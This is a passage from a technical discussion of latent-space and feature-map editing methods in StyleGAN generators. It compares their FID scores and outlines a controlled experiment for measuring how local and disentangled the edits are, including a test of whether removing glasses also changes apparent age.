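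This extra locality didn't make the FID worse. For the four main edits, the FID was between 28.9 and 29.9 for *PandA*, between 29.6 and 31.5 for style channels and between 29.5 and 31.7 for SeFa. GANSpace's FID was similar except for the mouth-opening edit, where it reached 46.9. All these values are far above the FID that StyleGAN normally reaches on FFHQ. The cause is probably something the tests share, such as the smaller sample of 10,000 images, so only the differences between methods are informative.

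The evidence favours feature maps for local edits. But the comparison comes from the team that proposed the winning method, and all its edits are local. Its main score would be misleading for ageing, since grey hair would count as a side effect if the chosen region were the face. The comparison also includes no generator trained to have interpretable filters, so it can't show whether such training is worthwhile.

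### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test could compare three versions of one trained StyleGAN2. The first stays unchanged. The second undergoes further training with Li and colleagues' method. The third gets the same inserted function and the same number of training steps, but without the interpretability terms. Comparing the second with the third would show how much those terms reduce image quality.

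Researchers would then look for directions, style channels and filter groups in all three versions, using the same labels and the same amount of time for human inspection. They would also need random directions and random filter groups as controls. The test edits should include the three above, and some should use images without a fixed layout, such as churches.

Making the edits equally strong is harder. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) moves every method's latent code by the same distance, on the grounds that a method is better if it reaches the desired change over a shorter distance. This can work for comparing directions, but swapping feature maps involves no such distance. Pajouheshgar and colleagues instead match the total perceptual change in the image. However, if half of the change from an edit meant for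 the mouth falls on the background, less is left for the mouth, so this approach mixes strength with side effects.

Matching the change in the target attribute, as Wu and colleagues do, is the best choice for a named attribute. A swap can take part if one blends the original feature maps f with the copied ones f′:

$$f_t = f + t\,(f' - f), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and raises t until the target score has changed enough. For the shape of a mouth, the target could be the positions of landmarks on the lips instead of a classifier's score.

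For every edit, the researchers would report:

- the share of *all* images in which the edit reached the target, with failures included
- the changes in other attributes and in identity, measured by networks that played no part in finding the edit
- the change outside the region, but only for edits that should stay in one
- the FID before and after the edit, and the judgements of people who don't know which method produced which image

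The glasses test needs equal numbers of young and old faces. Suppose 90% of the generated people with glasses are old, and an edit that removes glasses works only on old faces. It would succeed on 90% of a random sample but only 50% of a balanced one. The classifiers that check for side effects should also be trained on balanced photographs, or they may classify a face as younger just because its glasses are gone.

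The result for glasses would be the most informative of the three. If ablating filters removed the glasses without changing apparent age, while removing them with even a corrected direction still made people look younger, the generator would have separate parts for glasses and age that the direction failed to separate. If both edits changed apparent age, the layers after the edited filters might be linking glasses to age, and the next step would be to repeat the ablation in those layers.
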